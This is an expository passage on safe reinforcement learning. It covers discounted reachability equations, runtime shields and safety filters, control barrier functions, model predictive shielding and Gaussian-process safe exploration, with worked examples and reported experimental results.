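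The equation above doesn't reliably correct a bad first guess. Suppose the network starts with V = −10 everywhere. In every state whose margin is at least −10, the smaller of g(s) and −10 is −10, so the equation already holds and learning changes nothing. The planner's sweeps avoid this problem only because they start with V = g.

The usual remedy, which Fisac and others proposed in 2019, is to mix in some of the current margin:

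V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}.

The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, can be read as the chance that the run continues after each step. Each sweep now multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This makes the update a *contraction*, so the equation has exactly one solution and sweeps converge to it from any starting guess.

The solution is no longer the true V. Call it V_γ. It is never lower than V, and the proof takes two lines:

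1. Putting the true V into the right-hand side gives (1 − γ)g(s) + γV(s), which is at least V(s) because g(s) ≥ V(s).
2. Higher estimates on the right never give a lower result, so further sweeps can't bring the numbers back below V, and these sweeps converge to V_γ.

The discounted equation therefore never rejects a recoverable state, but it can pass a doomed one. With γ = 0.9, the doomed state (3, 3) gets −0.61 and is still rejected. The state (6, 4) gets −0.05, which is barely negative. For (10, 5), also doomed, the result is

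0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−0.05) ≈ 0.86,

so the car appears to have room to spare. The large margin at the moment outweighs the crash four steps later. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects this state but not faster ones, since (36, 9) is doomed and gets 0.18. Practitioners usually raise γ towards 1 during training, which shrinks the error but also weakens the contraction.

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of learning labels doomed states as safe. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, then learned a safety value for that fixed walking policy. A state is "doomed" here if that policy will fail from it. The tasks were walking on flat ground, walking on rough ground and avoiding moving obstacles. With γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, the discounted method labeled between 49% and 60% of doomed states as safe. It also gave warnings late, covering only about 22%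 of the time in which a warning was possible.

Their alternative covers more future steps in each update. It draws a random number of steps n, averaging about 100, and records the worst score over those steps. It then uses the network's estimate for what comes after, but only with a probability that shrinks as n grows. This probability makes the update a contraction, and a separate setting, λ, controls how many steps the update covers. The method wrongly classified 0.2% of doomed states as safe on flat ground and about 6% on the other two tasks.

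When Chen and colleagues cut their own method back to a single step, without the discounted formula, it passed 47% to 60% of doomed states, almost as many as the discounted method, so the discount was not the main cause of the difference. One-step updates spread information about a fall to earlier states only one step at a time, as in the car's sweeps, and each network had just 2,000 training updates. The longer updates helped less on a real robot, where the method using them passed 20% of doomed states in the balance task and 31% in the obstacle task, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted method. The paper's proof also implies that Chen and colleagues' solution errs towards optimism whenever λ is below 1.

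Another option is to drop the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains on a limited horizon that grows in stages, so the exact value spreads backwards from the end, much as V_0, V_1 and V_2 do in the table. However, a value for K steps does not rule out a violation at step K + 1.

### Equations that keep the sign

An agent that only needs to know whether a state is recoverable can use the sign of V and ignore its size. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, use this to get a contraction without passing doomed states. They discount each future margin directly, so a margin t steps ahead counts as γ^t g(s_t). Since γ^t is positive, a negative margin stays negative however far away it is. In discrete time, the equation for staying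 safe becomes

W(s) = min{g(s), γ × max over actions of W(s′)}.

For the doomed state (10, 5), with γ = 0.9, the first violation comes at step 4 with a margin of −1, so W = −0.9⁴ ≈ −0.66. The exact solution therefore classifies this state as unsafe, although V_γ classified it as safe.

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that this equation has a single solution, and that it matches the one from Hamilton–Jacobi theory. They tested the method on a simulated car that drives at constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a circular area. A neural network learned a boundary for the unsafe region that closely matched the one from a standard grid solver. The training used a known model of the car. They leave open whether the method always converges with neural networks and how to extend it to random transitions.

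Over an endless run, W keeps the sign but doesn't show how large the margin is in recoverable states. Margins are bounded, so γ^t g(s_t) shrinks to zero along a path that stays safe forever, and W is exactly 0 in every recoverable state. A car that barely stops at the floor gets the same value as one that stops with 30 cells to spare. A distant violation also gives a value very close to zero. With γ = 0.9, a margin of −1 that is 50 steps ahead gives about −0.005, and a small error in the network could turn that positive.

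*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) reports this kind of numerical trouble in a related problem, where the agent must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In theory, its discount doesn't change which states qualify, but strong discounting pushed some values almost to zero within a few sweeps, so the computation met its stopping rule before those values had the right sign. The paper calls this "false convergence".

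Rao and colleagues change a different part of the problem. Their equation puts the task reward and the safety value together, by capping the expected reward from each action at the safety value of the policy being learned. Leaving out disturbances, it reads

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g(s)} + γ min{r + E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a)},

where r is the reward and Q_safe is the safety value after taking action a. An action that leads to a violation has a low cap, so no amount of later reward makes it attractive. A safe action near the floor could also have a low cap, and to prevent this the designer multiplies all margins by a large constant.

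This removes the need to compute V before training a policy, but Q_safe still uses the discounted equation from 2019, so the set of recoverable states it identifies becomes exact only as γ approaches 1. The convergence proof covers finite state spaces, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks. In tests on 11 simulated control tasks, the average cost per episode was at most 0.03.

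### When transitions are random

With random transitions, V(s′) differs from one possible next state to another, and it is tempting to put its average into the equation:

V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of E[V(s′)]}.

Averaging the future margins before taking the minimum can give the wrong answer. Suppose the water tank, whose floor is 1 litre, now holds 2 litres, a margin of 1. The next state is equally likely to be one whose lowest future margin is 5 or one whose lowest future margin is −3. The average of 5 and −3 is 1, so the equation gives min{1, 1} = 1 and the state looks safe. But the lowest margin of the whole run is 1 in the first case, because the current margin counts too, and −3 in the second. The average lowest margin is therefore −1, and half of all runs from this state fall below the floor.

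Averaging first lets the good outcome cancel the bad one, although in the good outcome the run's lowest margin can't rise above the current one. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, trace the problem to Jensen's inequality. For a floor, it says that the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages:

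E[min{g, X}] ≤ min{g, E[X]}.

The error is therefore always optimistic. Rao and colleagues' safety equation has this form, with the average inside the minimum. They assume in their proof that the learned safety value is negative for every action with any chance of leaving the recoverable states. That assumption does not hold in the tank example.

#### Carrying the lowest margin in the state

One correct method adds the lowest margin so far, m, to the state. For a run of T steps, let U_t(s, m) be the best expected final value of m when the agent is in state s at step t. Then

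U_T(s, m) = m,

U_t(s, m) = max over actions of E[U_{t+1}(s′, min{m, g(s′)})],

starting from m = g(s_0). The minimum now applies within each possible outcome, before any averaging. For the tank it gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1, as it should.

The policy has to take m, the lowest margin so far, as input because the best action can depend on it. Dipping to −2 doesn't lower the minimum for an agent that has already been down to −3, but it lowers the minimum by at least 6 for one that has never gone below 4. *To the Max* (2024), which deals with the highest reward in a run rather than the lowest margin, gives a simple random environment where the equation without this extra information produces the wrong policy. With the extra information, the equation's update is a contraction, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can use the equation.

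The larger state space makes planning slower. A policy that optimizes only m may also go in circles and never reach its goal, because once m is low, visiting more states above that level doesn't change it. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues encountered this problem in their planner and solved it by setting a deadline.

#### Computing the probability of staying above the floor

The expected lowest margin can be positive even when the risk of breaking the rule is large. Suppose the braking car is on ice, and each attempt to brake works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the speed unchanged. If d can go below zero to show how far the car would overshoot, the expected lowest margin from (5, 3) is about +0.33. But the car breaks the rule in about 20% of runs.

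A planner that must meet a stated probability can compute that probability directly. Let p_t(s) be the highest achievable chance of staying above the floor from step t to the end of the run. Then

p_T(s) = 1 if g(s) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise,

p_t(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′ | s, a) p_{t+1}(s′) if g(s) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

*Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) derives the recursion for a fixed policy, following 2008 work by Abate and others. Each state gets a 1 if it is above the floor and a 0 if it isn't. The product of these numbers along a run is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise, so the average of the product is the probability of a safe run. The recursion needs no record of the past because the current state's number is already known and can be moved outside the average, which isn't possible when the number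 is inside a minimum.

For the car on ice at speed 3, over a run long enough for it to stop, the recursion gives:

| Distance d | Highest chance of staying above the floor |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 72.9% |
| 5 | 80.2% |
| 6 | 88.2% |
| 7 | 96.3% |

With reliable brakes, 4 cells were enough. On ice, a designer who wants a 95% chance of safety needs 7.

*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) gives recursions of this kind for the best policy, over finite and infinite runs, and notes that choosing actions at random never raises the best probability. Under a limit on expected cost, however, choosing randomly between two paths can increase the reward.

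Requiring certainty can leave very few acceptable states. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) characterises the states from which some policy stays within the constraint with probability 1. On ice, only a stationary car qualifies, since the brakes of a moving car could fail at every step until it reaches the wall. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives the same answer if brake failure is treated as a disturbance, because the method is based on the worst case. Ganai and colleagues warn that this can make the result far too cautious when disturbances are random rather than adversarial.

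If every step of an endless run carries an unavoidable risk of at least 0.1%, the chance of staying safe forever is zero whatever the agent does, so this probability can't help the agent choose between actions. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) instead uses a discounted probability, which is exactly the chance of staying safe until a random end time. The run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 steps, and violations after the end don't count.

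*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts a related quantity, the probability of reaching a set of states known to be safe without a failure on the way. An arrival after t steps counts as β^t, where β is the discount factor. The discounted value is above zero in exactly the same states as the undiscounted probability. When transitions are deterministic, a value above zero means the agent can certainly reach the safe set without failing. When they are random, it may mean only a one-in-a-million chance, so a designer who needs a 95% chance of success has to use the undiscounted probability.

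## How do shields and safety filters keep an agent above the floor?

An agent can stay in recoverable states without learning which states those are, if another component checks each action before it takes effect. Computer scientists call this component a *shield*, and control engineers usually call it a *safety filter*. Its designer needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, but doesn't need to know how the agent chooses them. The same shield can therefore protect a neural network in training, a finished policy or a planner.

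### Reporting and intervening

A *runtime monitor* watches an agent and reports when it breaks a rule or is about to. A shield also changes what the agent does. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains that most tools for monitoring software check only the events so far. Even the tools that intervene usually wait until the sequence of events is about to break the rule.

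For a physical system such as the braking car, that can be too late. A shield has to reject any action that leads to a doomed state, even if the violation is still several steps away.

### A game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield by solving a game between the agent and the environment. The agent wins if play never leaves the states above the floor. The environment may do anything that the designer's model permits, including the worst thing, so the method needs no probabilities. The solution takes four steps:

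1. Let W be the set of all states above the floor.
2. Delete from W every state where each available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly those actions whose possible next states all lie in W.

The procedure must end because there are finitely many states and every pass except the last deletes at least one. The remaining states are the recoverable ones, that is, those where the safety value function is at least zero.

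The paper's water tank shows how this works. A controller opens or closes an inflow valve once per second. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, while customers draw between 0 and 1. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Counting in whole litres, the passes delete these states:

| Pass | Tank could run low | Tank could overflow |
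|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 litres | 100 litres or more |
| 1 | 1 litre, valve must stay closed for another second or more | 98 or 99 litres, valve must stay open for another second or more |
| 2 | 2 litres, valve must stay closed for 2 more seconds | 96 or 97 litres, valve must stay open for 2 more seconds |
| 3 | None | None |

The shield forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave 2 litres with the valve stuck closed for two more seconds, which is a deleted state. It also forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because opening it at 94 could leave 96 litres with the valve stuck open. Both rules come from looking ahead and are not in the original requirements.

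The model can be much coarser than the real environment, as long as it includes everything the environment might do. In another of the paper's examples, the only information a car's shield receives is whether a wall lies within 60 pixels of the car and on which side. If the model includes every possible behaviour and the agent starts in W, the floor is certain to hold from the first step of training.

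#### Minimal interference

A shield could keep the agent safe by blocking nearly every action, so Alshiekh and colleagues also require *minimal interference*, meaning that the shield may block an action only if it could endanger safety. In their proof, they consider an environment that fits the model and everything the agent has seen so far, and in which every move the model permits has a positive probability. If the shield blocks an action, the environment has a winning reply to it in the game. Because that reply has a positive probability, permitting the action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. Any shield that works in every environment fitting the model must therefore block the same action.

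A shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model. If the true outflow from the tank never exceeded half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be safe, but a shield built for outflows of up to 1 litre per second would still block it.

#### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent decides. A *preemptive* shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A pre-shield requires an agent that can accept a changing list of actions, while a post-shield also works with a finished policy that was not designed to accept such a list.

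When a shield replaces an unsafe action that the agent proposed, the designer can either penalize the proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. A penalty gives the agent a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the proposal gets the replacement's reward instead, the agent can learn to value an unsafe proposal as highly as a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

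The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. This follows the agent's preferences more closely than substituting an arbitrary safe action, and the agent can learn about several actions in one step.

A learning algorithm can still converge with a shield in place. The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on any Markov decision process also converges on this one. This argument assumes that the shield picks replacement actions by a fixed rule. It also assumes that the agent sees the shield's internal state, such as the number of seconds since the valve last moved, whenever that state affects which actions the shield allows.

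Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order while avoiding walls. One grid had bombs on which it could not linger, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- **Driving.** A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training. With one it never crashed and learned faster.
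- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, but not while it has plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance.
- **The water tank.** Agents with and without a shield found the best policy, and the shielded ones found it much sooner.

Computing the shields took two seconds or less in the grid worlds, the driving task and the water tank. In the grid world with the opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for the shield's corrections found the best path.

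### Acceptable risk

A shield that must guarantee safety blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however unlikely. It would allow the car on ice only to stand still. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) instead compare each action with the safest one available.

Let p(s, a) be the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. Let p*(s) be the lowest such probability among the actions available in s. The shield permits a if

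δ · p(s, a) ≤ p*(s),

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. At δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk.

With δ = 0.5, if the safest action has a 2% risk, the shield permits an action with a 3% risk and blocks one with a 10% risk. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. If the safest action has a 50% risk, the shield permits every action. The rule therefore loosens as the safest action gets riskier, and it always leaves at least one action available. A fixed cap on risk is easier to interpret but can rule out every action, in which case the shield has to fall back on the safest one.

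This approach needs transition probabilities, including how other agents are likely to move. Jansen and colleagues estimated these by watching the other agents in small test arenas. In the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots while ghosts give chase, they left the dots out of the safety model because dots affect only the score. This cut one maze from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. They also looked only ten steps ahead and computed the risk from each ghost separately. The table gives the results over 300 training games:

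| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340 but produced no wins. Three or four ghosts can surround Pac-Man in ways that a ten-step look-ahead doesn't reveal in time. In a simulated warehouse with several forklifts, the shield checked decisions only at the crossings nearest the exit. The success rate rose from 16% without a shield to 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight.

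Jansen and colleagues also suggest lowering δ temporarily when the agent stops making progress. That lets the agent move again, but only by accepting more risk.

#### Small permissions that add up

A relative limit on each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. In an example adapted from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), an agent comes to two optional shortcuts and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. Each shortcut it takes adds its own 10% risk.

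At either shortcut, the lowest achievable risk is 10%. Taking the shortcut raises it to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A shield with δ = 0.5 permits this, because 19% is less than twice 10%. An agent that takes both shortcuts fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If there were twenty shortcuts and the agent took them all, it would fail with probability 89%, and the shield would have permitted every step. The risk calculation for each action assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield doesn't require it to.

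A shield can instead track the total risk added during the run. If the limit for the whole run is 20%, the agent can add 10 percentage points to the unavoidable risk. The shield permits the first shortcut, which adds 9 points, and blocks the second, which would add another 8.1 (9 points times the 90% chance of getting that far). Heck and colleagues call this an *optimistic* shield.

The shield's name reflects what it assumes about branches the agent didn't take. For example, a coin toss might send the agent to a left or a right room, each with one safe action and one fatal action, with the chance of death limited to 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever it is, meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always dies. When an agent in the left room chooses the fatal action, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right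 room. Permitting the fatal action in both rooms lets through the policy that always dies, but blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy, so a designer has to give up either the guarantee or some harmless behaviour. When the limit is exactly zero, the classical shield avoids this trade-off.

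The optimistic shield doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit, and would permit both fatal actions in the coin example. A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent took the worst actions on every branch it didn't visit. This enforces the limit, but in experiments the shield permitted only the actions that a classical shield would.

Heck and colleagues' more useful alternative adds permissions gradually. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of actions the agent proposed and permits each one if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the coin example, it might permit the fatal action on the left and then refuse it on the right. These shields enforced the limit and were much more permissive than the other safe shields, but they can need very large logs.

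The order of the log matters because early permissions use up the allowance. The shield must also add permissions only after a run ends. If it added them during the run, it would approve the left action in runs that go left and the right action in runs that go right, and the agent would always die.

#### Computing the shield while the agent moves

Calculating the risk of every action in advance takes hours for a large maze and produces a large table. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute risks during the run, and only for the decisions the agent is about to face. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. While a snake travels down a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each direction it could take at the next crossing, considering everywhere the other snake could be by then.

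Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest of 200 measured cases. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and looking almost 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average. Because the computing time has no upper bound, the method suits agents that can safely wait for an answer, as a robot at a corridor junction usually can, but not a car on a motorway.

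In 100 test games, an agent that trained and played with the shield won 96, compared with 54 for an agent that trained without one. The shield prevented every loss by collision during training. But the shield checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can still let the snake enter a position where every later move is dangerous.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) adjusts the agent's policy instead of blocking actions outright. The shield computes a safer policy from the original policy and noisy sensor readings. This calculation is differentiable, so a neural network can be trained through it with gradient descent. According to the paper, this gives deep reinforcement learning a convergence guarantee that it lacks with shields that reject actions.

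### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Steering angles and motor torques vary continuously, so a shield can't list all the permitted ones. A *control barrier function* describes them with an inequality. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is negative in every state below the floor, and requires

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t),

where η is greater than 0 and at most 1. In one step, h may lose at most a fraction η of its current value. If h starts at zero or above, then after t steps it is at least (1 − η)^t times its starting value, so it can't become negative.

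When the agent proposes an action a_prop, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to it:

minimise ½‖a − a_prop‖² over all actions a that satisfy the inequality.

Suppose a robot is 10 metres west of a wall, with h equal to its distance from the wall and η = 0.2. After the next step, the distance must be at least 0.8 × 10 = 8 metres. The agent proposes to move 4 metres east and 3 metres north. The nearest permitted action is 2 metres east and 3 metres north, so the filter shortens the eastward movement and leaves the northward movement unchanged. From 8 metres, the robot may move at most 1.6 metres closer. Each step can cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance, so the robot can keep approaching the wall without ever touching it.

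This choice of h works because the robot can stop within one step, which the braking car can't do. At 12 cells and speed 5, the car's margin is 11, and the inequality with η = 0.2 requires its next margin to be at least 8.8. Even if the car brakes, it moves to 8 cells, where its margin is 7. No action satisfies the inequality, although the car can still stop in time. The car's barrier therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance.

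The safety value function V can serve as a barrier function, which requires the value after each step to be at least (1 − η) times the current value. Braking leaves V unchanged, so it meets this requirement in every recoverable state. At 10 cells and speed 2, V is 8, so with η = 0.5 the next value must be at least 4. The filter rejects accelerating, which would give 3, and allows holding the speed, which gives 6. A shield that only checks whether V stays at or above zero would allow both. The barrier therefore slows the agent earlier and more gradually than this plain check, and setting η to 1 makes the two the same. V is hard to compute for most systems, so designers often use another function that is negative in every unrecoverable state but also rejects some recoverable ones.

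In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe a version that Cheng and others combined with reinforcement learning in 2019. It uses a model of the form

s_{t+1} = A(s_t) + B(s_t)a_t + D(s_t),

where the designer knows A and B and the agent learns D from data. For D they use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a range of uncertainty to each prediction. The action enters this model linearly. If h is also an *affine* function, meaning a weighted sum of the state's coordinates plus a constant, finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly at every step.

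The guarantee depends on the known part of the system having this form and on the Gaussian process giving accurate ranges, and even then it holds only with high probability. Zhao and colleagues consider the method hard to apply to general nonlinear systems with many variables. Könighofer and colleagues add in their enforcement survey that affine barriers have to be overly conservative. An affine barrier has a flat boundary, so using one to keep a robot out of a round pond puts everything beyond a straight line off limits, including the dry ground on either side of the water.

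Zhao and colleagues also cover filters that use a learned estimate of future cost instead of a barrier. One draws new actions from the agent's policy until it finds one with a low enough estimated cost, which takes time and can reduce reward. Another adjusts the proposed action in small steps that lower the estimated cost. Neither can guarantee that the agent stays above the floor unless the estimate is correct.

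### Keeping a way back

*Model predictive shielding* avoids computing the set of recoverable states altogether. The designer supplies a *backup policy*, which is a simple way of reaching safety, such as braking until the car stops. Before the agent acts, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
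3. If the backup policy reaches a safe resting state without a violation, the shield permits the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the backup policy's action instead.

When the braking car is 10 cells from the wall at speed 2, the shield lets it accelerate because the simulated brakes would still stop it 4 cells from the wall. Braking is always this car's safest option, so a shield that simulates far enough ahead permits the same actions as one that checks the safety value function.

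If the agent starts in a state from which the backup policy can keep it safe, and the simulation is accurate, then by induction it always stays in such states. The shield permits only actions that lead to another such state, and following the backup policy also leads to one.

The method needs no grid or table, so it can handle continuous systems with many variables. But it checks only one way of reaching safety. A car whose backup policy can only brake has to slow down for an obstacle it could easily steer around. Könighofer and colleagues note that this design also interferes more than a game-based shield. It imposes one particular safe action instead of letting the agent choose any safe action.

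#### Planning a better recovery

Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the backup policy as a test of safety but seldom carry it out. When the shield rejects an action, a planner searches for a sequence of n actions that earns the most reward while passing only through states that the backup policy could save. It maximises

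r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_{n−1} + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n),

where Q is the learning agent's own estimate of the reward that will follow. The agent carries out the first action of the plan, and the shield runs the check again at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the shield falls back on the backup policy.

The planner also helps train the agent. Each rejected action goes into the training data with a large penalty, and each planned action goes in with the reward it earned, so the agent learns from a better alternative as well as from its mistake.

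In eight of the paper's 13 tasks, a simulated agent had to get past moving obstacles or through gaps in rotating walls. The agents either could accelerate in any direction or had two independently driven wheels. The table shows five of these tasks, with results averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Agent | Interventions per episode: standard | Interventions per episode: dynamic | Final return: standard | Final return: dynamic |
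|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | Accelerates freely | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles | Two-wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One rotating wall | Accelerates freely | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick rotating walls | Accelerates freely | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating walls | Two-wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The standard method's weakness is clearest in the fourth row, where the backup policy pushed the agent back whenever it tried to pass the first gap. Most of these agents never learned to get through because the shield kept them from gaining the experience they needed. The dynamic version let agents attempt the gap safely and learn from the planner's route.

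Planning took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened, using unoptimised code. The search grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, n, which was five in the experiments. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, given unlimited search, the reward lost during recovery shrinks in proportion to γ^n. With γ = 0.99, however, γ^5 is still 0.95, so the experiments are better evidence for using short horizons than the theorem is. The method also requires a perfect, deterministic model.

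### What a shield costs in reward

Critics object that shields make agents overcautious and reduce their reward. Some of that loss comes from the floor itself, because if the most rewarding states are below it, every method that enforces the floor has to give them up. A shield should be judged by how much more reward the agent loses than the floor requires.

In principle, a shield can enforce the floor without any further loss of reward. A game-based shield with an exact model permits every action that keeps the agent recoverable, so the best policy that respects the floor remains available. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, extend the idea to shields that also make an agent do something eventually, such as visit a charging station. During the run, the operator can adjust how strongly the shield pushes the agent towards that goal. They prove that if the agent can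 get from any state in the permitted region to any other, a weak enough push brings its expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum. No setting can recover rewards that are available only below the floor.

In practice, shields often block more than they need to, which can reduce the agent's reward. In the Snake experiments, an agent whose shield had a 1% risk limit earned slightly less during training than one whose shield had a 50% limit and also penalised blocked actions. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the other snake time to eat its own apples and win. On a task with fixed obstacles in Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the agent earned −1.8 with the standard shield and 20.2 with the dynamic one. Two methods that train the agent to respect a constraint, without a shield, earned 33.0 and 34.1 on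 the same task, with an average of 0.9 and 6.4 violations per episode.

But agents trained without a shield can also be too cautious. On all eight tasks with moving obstacles or walls, the three methods without a shield finished with negative average returns. Their agents had learned from the penalties to avoid both the obstacles and the goal. Agents with the standard shield had a positive return on six of the eight tasks, and those with the dynamic shield had one on all eight.

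Several of the favourable results come from tasks where acting safely also increases reward. A collision in Pac-Man or Snake ends the game and costs points, so preventing collisions raises the score. The enforcement survey reports that shields improved learning in several papers when safety and the task were aligned. In Seaquest, where the two rules had less to do with the score, the shield did not affect performance. None of these experiments shows what happens when the agent could earn much more by going below the floor.

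Another cost appears only when someone switches the shield off. Könighofer and colleagues trained four Snake agents, rewarded them for cutting off the opponent, and had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% limit, plus penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
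| Shield with a 50% limit, plus penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

The agents trained behind a shield had never experienced the collisions it prevented, and they played worse without it. Penalizing blocked actions helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties fall on moves that might lead to a collision, which may make it harder for the agent to learn what is actually dangerous.

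With the shield on, all four agents finished within 19 wins of one another. Using the shield during training made training safer but hardly changed how well the agent played afterwards. If crashes during training do no harm, as in a simulator, a designer could train without a shield, add one before deployment and expect similar results on a task like this.

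## How can an agent explore when it does not yet know which states are above the floor?

A shield needs a model that marks which states are below the floor, but a rover on unmapped ground has no such model. It can learn how safe a spot is only by measuring there or nearby, and under a strict floor it can't drive onto unsafe ground to test it. Safe exploration methods therefore start from at least one state that the designer knows is safe, and they assume that similar states have similar safety scores. The problem would have no solution if scores could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring states, because measuring one state would then give no information about the next.

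Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built these assumptions into an algorithm called SafeMDP. It extends SafeOpt, a 2015 method for tuning, for example, a medical treatment without ever trying a harmful setting. SafeOpt can jump directly from one setting to any other, but a rover has to drive through the states in between. SafeMDP assumes that movement is not random and that the agent knows where each action leads, so only the scores are unknown.

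### Predicting scores from a distance

SafeMDP estimates scores with a Gaussian process, which gives every state a predicted score μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on the *kernel*, a formula the designer chooses for how closely the scores of two states are related. Each state's error band runs from l(s) = μ(s) − βσ(s) to u(s) = μ(s) + βσ(s). A larger β widens the band and makes the agent more cautious.

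The algorithm also uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance. A new state s passes the score test if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ τ,

where d is the distance between the two states.

Suppose the floor is 2, the states lie in a line 1 metre apart, and the score changes by at most 0.5 per metre. At state 0 the prediction is 4 ± 0.8, so the lower end of the band is 3.2. The score is therefore at least 2.7 at state 1 and 2.2 at state 2, and both states pass. At state 3 it could be as low as 1.7, so state 3 fails. If the agent stays at state 0 and takes more measurements that narrow the band to 4 ± 0.3, the lower end rises to 3.7 and state 3 passes too, with a score of at least 2.2.

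### A way in and a way back

A state that passes the score test must also be *reachable* and *returnable* before the agent may enter it. It is reachable if one action leads to it from the current safe set. It is returnable if the agent can get back from it to the current safe set through states that pass the score test. In the example, the agent has to wait a round before entering state 2 because it is two moves from state 0.

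The second condition is stricter than recoverability, because it also rules out safe places that the agent can't leave. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of careful skiers, who avoid a valley that has no lift.

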